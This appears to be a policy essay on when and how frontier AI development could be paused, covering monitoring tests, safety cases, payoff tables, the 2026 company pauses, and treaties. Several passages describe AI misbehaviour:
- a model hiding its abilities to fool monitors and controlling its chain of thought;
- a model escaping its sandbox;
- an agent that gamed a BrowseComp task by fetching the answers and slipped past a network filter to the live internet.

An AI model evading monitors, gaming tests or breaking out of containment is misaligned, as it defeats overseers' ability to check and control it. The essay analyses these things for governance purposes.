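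The exemption for safety work is probably the largest gap, because much safety research also advances capabilities. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, makes the model easier to both monitor and improve. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capabilities for itself. It also compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for coding agents, which its author works with, and reports that one agent twice ignored a rule in capital letters. Technical controls would be more reliable. A company could make the new model available only to named safety teams and record every use for outside evaluators.

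### Monitoring as a release condition

Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well developers can tell what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. Pachocki expects the main ways of checking alignment to become less reliable, and he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone.

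Kaplan accepts that the problem is real. Stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to. But he thinks developers could still track specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they made independent monitoring models stronger as the main models grew. That is plausible for actions that leave traces, but stronger monitors would help less against bad advice that looks like an honest mistake.

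The claim "we can monitor the model" is too vague to end a pause. A regulator could ask a team to make the model secretly attempt forbidden actions and count how many the monitor caught. If the monitor caught all of 300 attempts, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them caught.

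Even a good monitor can miss some forbidden actions when agents do enough tasks. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and try something forbidden in 1 task out of 100,000. A monitor that caught 99% of these attempts would still miss about one every ten days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single missed attempt could do and whether staff could reverse it. The staged attempts used to test a monitor may also be easier to catch than real ones, especially if a model can recognise a test.

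### Safety cases, outside evaluation and fixed dates

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For AI, developers might argue that a model can't escape, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that training has left the model with no tendency to try. They would need separate evidence for each claim. Requiring a safety case is broader than requiring a monitoring test, because developers could resume with a weaker monitor if they had strong evidence that the model couldn't do much harm.

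Pachocki wants developers to "red-team" safety cases by having people try to break the argument. They should look above all for flaws that undermine several claims at once. Suppose the claim about the model's abilities has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the claim about monitoring has a 10% chance. If the errors are independent, there is a 2% chance that both are wrong. But a model that hides its abilities in tests might fool the monitors too. A 5% chance of such a shared flaw would raise the chance that both are wrong to almost 7%.

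The company writes the safety case, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help its argument. Mowshowitz has the same worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He doesn't see how anyone could specify a report that would be hard to game, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

Outside evaluation, the usual answer, can check whether a condition has been met but doesn't supply the condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard the judgement can be even with unusually good access. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on that information. If an evaluator has to decide whether a pause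 should end, it must be told beforehand what the developer has to prove and whether the pause continues if the evidence is inconclusive.

A fixed end date is much simpler. Nobody can dispute whether 90 days have passed, and competitors know how long they would have to wait. But the pause ends on that date even if researchers have just found a serious flaw, and it continues until then even if they have already fixed everything they know about. A date alone also gives a company no reason to use the time well.

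These conditions work better together. A pause could last at least 60 days, to give outsiders time to examine the model, and continue until a regulator accepted a safety case that METR or a similar group had tried to refute. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that this sort of plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. Publishing the standard in advance and requiring written reasons for each decision would reduce that danger but not remove it. The law should also set a date for reviewing a pause that has lasted years, because in Bostrom's models further waiting is worthwhile only while it still makes the system noticeably safer.

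### No stated probability of catastrophe

Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe in their proposals. IT之家 lists tests, audits and delays as the alternatives in Kaplan's reply, but no risk limit. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he gives no numerical threshold for safety. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

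A pause trigger can reasonably leave out a probability. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear at the next level, so any probability he attached to a log-perplexity of 0.70 would be a guess. A company can sensibly stop and investigate before it knows how large the danger is.

The condition for ending a pause differs from the condition for starting one, because ending it means accepting whatever risk remains. Two companies could both promise to resume only with "sufficient safeguards", while one would accept a 1% chance of losing control and the other 10%. Even without a credible estimate of extinction risk, they could agree on limits for events that are easier to test, such as how often a monitor may miss a forbidden action. A regulator could then check those limits, and the public could see how much risk the companies were asking it to accept.

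## Whether a pause would be kept

Even a well-chosen trigger for a pause achieves nothing if developers reach it and continue anyway. Each has a reason to continue, because a company that does so while its rivals pause may end up ahead.

### The reward for continuing alone

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, are close to a launch worth 100 points of profit and influence if it succeeds. If both pause or both continue, they share the points equally. If only one continues, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 10% if both pause to work on safety, 30% if only one continues and 40% if both continue. The table shows the points each developer can expect under these invented numbers.

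| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| A continues | A 63, B 7 | A 30, B 30 |

Each developer has a higher expected score if both pause (0.9 × 50 = 45) than if both race (0.6 × 50 = 30). But if B pauses, A can raise its score to 63 by continuing. If B continues, A scores 30 by continuing and only 7 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bostrom warns that an international agreement to pause would create one.

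The result depends on how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be. In the table, a catastrophe is no worse than ending up with nothing. If each developer instead counts it as a loss of 100 points, pausing together is worth 35 points to each and breaking the pause is worth 33, so neither gains by breaking it. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would then be worth −10 points and pausing −23. Developers who fear a catastrophe this much mainly need to know that their rivals have really stopped. An agreement that includes less worried developers also needs penalties.

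Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of developer a company is. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with OpenAI's rivals. A worried developer would propose such a pause, but so would one that hoped to continue while the others stopped.

### What inspectors and penalties would have to achieve

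Suppose, in the original table, that inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a developer that secretly continues. Its rival then resumes, so the cheat gets 30 points instead of 63, minus a penalty of *F* points. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − *d*) × 63 + *d* × (30 − *F*) < 45, or *d* > 18/(33 + *F*)

With no penalty, inspectors have to catch at least 55% of cheats. A penalty of 30 points lowers that to 29%. If inspectors catch only 10% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed 147 points, which is more than the launch is worth.

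The inspectors also have to catch a violation before the developer builds a superintelligence. A court can fine a company after it illegally launches an ordinary product, but a fine means little to a developer that already controls a superintelligence.

False alarms make a pause harder to keep, because an honest developer gains less from an agreement that may collapse anyway. If there is a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation restarts the race, keeping the pause is worth only 42 points. Without penalties, inspectors would then have to catch 64% of cheats. Bostrom adds that accusations of cheating between countries could lead to conflict.

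The more developers promise to pause, the less likely it is that all of them will keep the promise. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of keeping it, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 59%.

### A leader's pause, a moratorium and a prohibition

Bostrom compares three forms of pause, which differ in how much they depend on other people's promises.

A leading developer could pause on its own until a rival catches up, without relying on promises that others could break. If the evidence of danger is strong by then, the rival might agree to stop too. But leads are short. Amodei says in the AP story that WSOC-TV carried that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

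If every American company paused together, they could use the longer lead over China. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. At the rates of safety progress that Bostrom assumes once AGI exists, a 12-month pause would cut a 50% risk to about 28%, but a second year would lower it only to about 25% because the fast progress would be over. Lifland's group expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any likely lead.

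A government moratorium can last longer, and it binds every company in the country, which solves the dilemma between them, but developers abroad can carry on. Bostrom also fears that an exemption for national security would push the work into military programmes with less openness and more interest in destructive uses, and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials impose it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement against AI.

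Only an international prohibition could also stop development abroad. If it covered military projects and had effective inspections, it would avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium. But with AI development stopped everywhere, the prohibition might never end, even once it was no longer needed, and Bostrom worries that the body enforcing it could become oppressive. If enforcement were weak, only the least cooperative states and secret programmes would continue developing AI. Bostrom thinks a limited deal is more feasible if American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

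### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. A pause might cause a recession, and people might then fight harder over what was left. It would prolong the dangers from existing AI systems by delaying better ones that could help control those dangers. Campaigners might become violent, or AI companies might band together and push safety researchers aside. If a pause came too early, or people called for one and nothing terrible happened, the public might stop listening.

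The 2023 open letter is a partial test of the last worry. The companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet in 2026 several of their leaders and more than a thousand of their employees called for the means to slow AI development. The letter evidently did not discredit the cause, though a real pause that cost a lot and achieved nothing might do more damage.

The most serious objection is that development would continue elsewhere, probably in China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. Anthropic's complaint about distillation supports this, since the company attributes the small American lead partly to copying.

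However, copying helps a follower more with catching up than with moving ahead. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and the United States pauses for two years. They could still learn from existing American models, so they might catch up in nine months. If they then advanced at half their old speed, they would finish the pause seven and a half months ahead, compared with 15 months at full speed. Nobody knows how much they would slow down. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, but weak against a pause shorter than its lead.

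### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two companies halted or postponed some of their own training with no agreement to protect them from rivals.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, and the largest run for longer | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next model |
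| What continued | Smaller training runs | Use without tools, and weaker models | Smaller research projects |
| Reason | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous cyber abilities in Astra | An agent reached the internet from a closed system | Better security and alignment |
| Who could check | OpenAI's staff and board | OpenAI's staff and board | Anthropic's staff and, in part, outside evaluators |
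| Cost, according to the company | Slower releases | A competitive disadvantage | A substantial delay when leads last only months |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause followed the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. Three weeks earlier, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to pause development. If they were right, OpenAI kept its promise late. It had launched Astra by 11 September, so the pause cannot have delayed that model for long.

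The September pause followed a much smaller incident but stopped more work. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes an agent that had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried other search engines directly. It also guessed that the task came from a public test called BrowseComp and downloaded the test's questions from the stored copy to look for the answer. A gap in the network filter let it reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

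OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training of its most capable models. It gave up on training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. It would resume training the others after confirming that it had closed the gap and after attacking its own system to look for more gaps. This condition for resuming was more specific than a promise to gather "more evidence of alignment". Engineers can confirm that they have closed a known gap, but it is much harder to show that no similar gap remains.

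The pause changed how OpenAI works. During it, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It has also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work.

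OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. A company may lose less from a training pause when it is short of computing power, since it can use idle training chips to serve customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. There is no sign that this shortage caused the pause, but it may have made the pause easier to accept.

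Anthropic used its delay to transfer dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began requiring its most sensitive training to run on computers that few employees can access. The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay because they continue after it ends.

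### What outsiders could verify

Tech Trenches makes the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's delay, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule, with new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November. Amodei says the company lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June, a delay much longer than six weeks.

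Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. The share price is weak evidence either way. It rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

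The criticism is right that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, but it goes too far about the halt itself. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that no large pretraining run took place in December, because such a run would occupy many chips for weeks and many employees would know about it. A rival deciding whether to pause as well needs to know only whether Anthropic has stopped. Companies that want others to trust a pause should therefore promise to do no training above a stated size before a stated date, which is easier to check than a delay to a private schedule.

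That check depends on the evaluators' access. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, the key step for verifying any slowdown. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with them, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz says that neither company is giving the full access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets. A company can also send these evaluators away, because the arrangement is voluntary and they lack a bank supervisor's legal powers.

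The 2026 pauses show that companies will pause for days or weeks without a guarantee from their rivals. Those pauses are poor evidence about whether companies would keep to a pause of a year or more, during which a company could lose its whole lead.

### From a brake pedal to a law

Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote the proposal with Marina Favaro, compared AI development to a car with no brake pedal. According to Quartz, Anthropic's conditions were that several leading developers in several countries would stop under the same terms and that each could verify that the others had stopped. The company warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It rejected an immediate pause by one company because that would only change who was in the lead. But five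 months later, it delayed a training run on its own.

In July, more than 1,200 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to did not want a pause. Their support for developing the tools is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on when to use them. The think tank IFP has since turned the request into recommendations that the United States use its AI talks with China to agree on guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them.

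Companies can't simply arrange a pause among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. *Coordinated Pausing* considers four versions of its scheme, in which developers pause under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, share an auditor whose findings would stop them all, or are legally required to pause. A legal requirement carries the least antitrust risk, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

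The closest thing to a common standard so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The accord calls for companies to set up safety controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. It is not legally enforceable, and none of these four layers specifies when a company should stop.

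Amodei went further in November and proposed a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices worked as the company described.
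- A waiting period would delay the use of a new model to improve later ones.
- Officials could block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Such a law would solve much of the dilemma inside the United States, because a company that stopped would know its American rivals had to follow the same rules. Whether it succeeded would depend on the government's power to block a model. Mowshowitz points out that the main companies already test their models, so compulsory tests add little unless failing one has consequences. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science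 of risk assessment is so weak. He still prefers leaving these judgements to the government, because companies can't be expected to weigh their own profits fairly against the public's risk.

### Treaties and the size of a hidden training run

A national law does not resolve the dilemma between countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024 to address it through a conditional pause. The version that Scholefield, Martin and Barten published in 2025 would require close oversight of models above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would still need a common definition of "unacceptable". Without one, each country might be lenient with its own companies.

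MIRI's draft agreement would stop much more, because it sets a limit of 10^24 operations and restricts research. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, keep them in declared facilities and let inspectors check how they were being used. To detect forbidden research, it would also rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

| Proposal | What it would verify | How |
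|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | That developers in several countries had stopped | Methods that do not yet exist |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | The pace of automated AI development | Tools that governments would help to develop |
| White House accord, September | That companies' safety controls work | Internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee |
| Amodei's principles, November | Risk assessments and safeguards | Government tests and embedded evaluators |
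| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The safety of models above a compute threshold | Audits under national AI safety institutes |
| MIRI's draft agreement | That nobody exceeds the training limit or does banned research | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence |

A country could hide a small forbidden training run more easily than a large one. An H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful training operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations over 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 chips and, with cooling, some 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use. Satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors find a site that large. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period would take only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors would have to find it by tracking the chips from the factory.

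Verification also gets harder over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so inspectors who looked only for enormous computing sites could eventually miss the training of a very capable model. A lower limit on computation would cover more dangerous training runs, but countries would have to accept much more intrusive inspections to enforce it. Even perfect tracking of chips would not reveal that a researcher had found a better algorithm.

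### Washington and Beijing

Neither government has embraced a slowdown. The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump played down calls to intervene, saying the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The White House accord came about two weeks later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

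The US government has nonetheless shown that it can halt or delay a model. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. These decisions were ad hoc and followed few published rules, so companies had no set condition to plan for, but they show that the government already has some of the powers it would need.

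Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry answered calls for a slowdown by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry called for open and inclusive development. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as a Cold War playbook for containing China. Other Chinese officials take the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI.

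Much of Beijing's objection concerns the terms. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what that cooperation would look like from Beijing's side. Export controls make it harder for China to cheat on an agreement, but they also give it less reason to sign one. Suppose a joint pause preserved an American lead and left China with 20 of the 100 points in the payoff table. China could then expect 18 points from pausing (0.9 × 20), compared with 30 from racing on equal terms. It would need more than a third of the points to prefer the pause. It would accept a smaller share if it expected to lose a race, so its willingness to sign depends partly on how far behind it believes it is.

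Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep a misunderstood incident from ending a pause, but it can't verify one. The short suspension Bostrom describes would be a larger step than a hotline, and it wouldn't require either country to reveal its models or accept a permanent limit. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the largest data centres were idle, although smaller secret training runs could continue.
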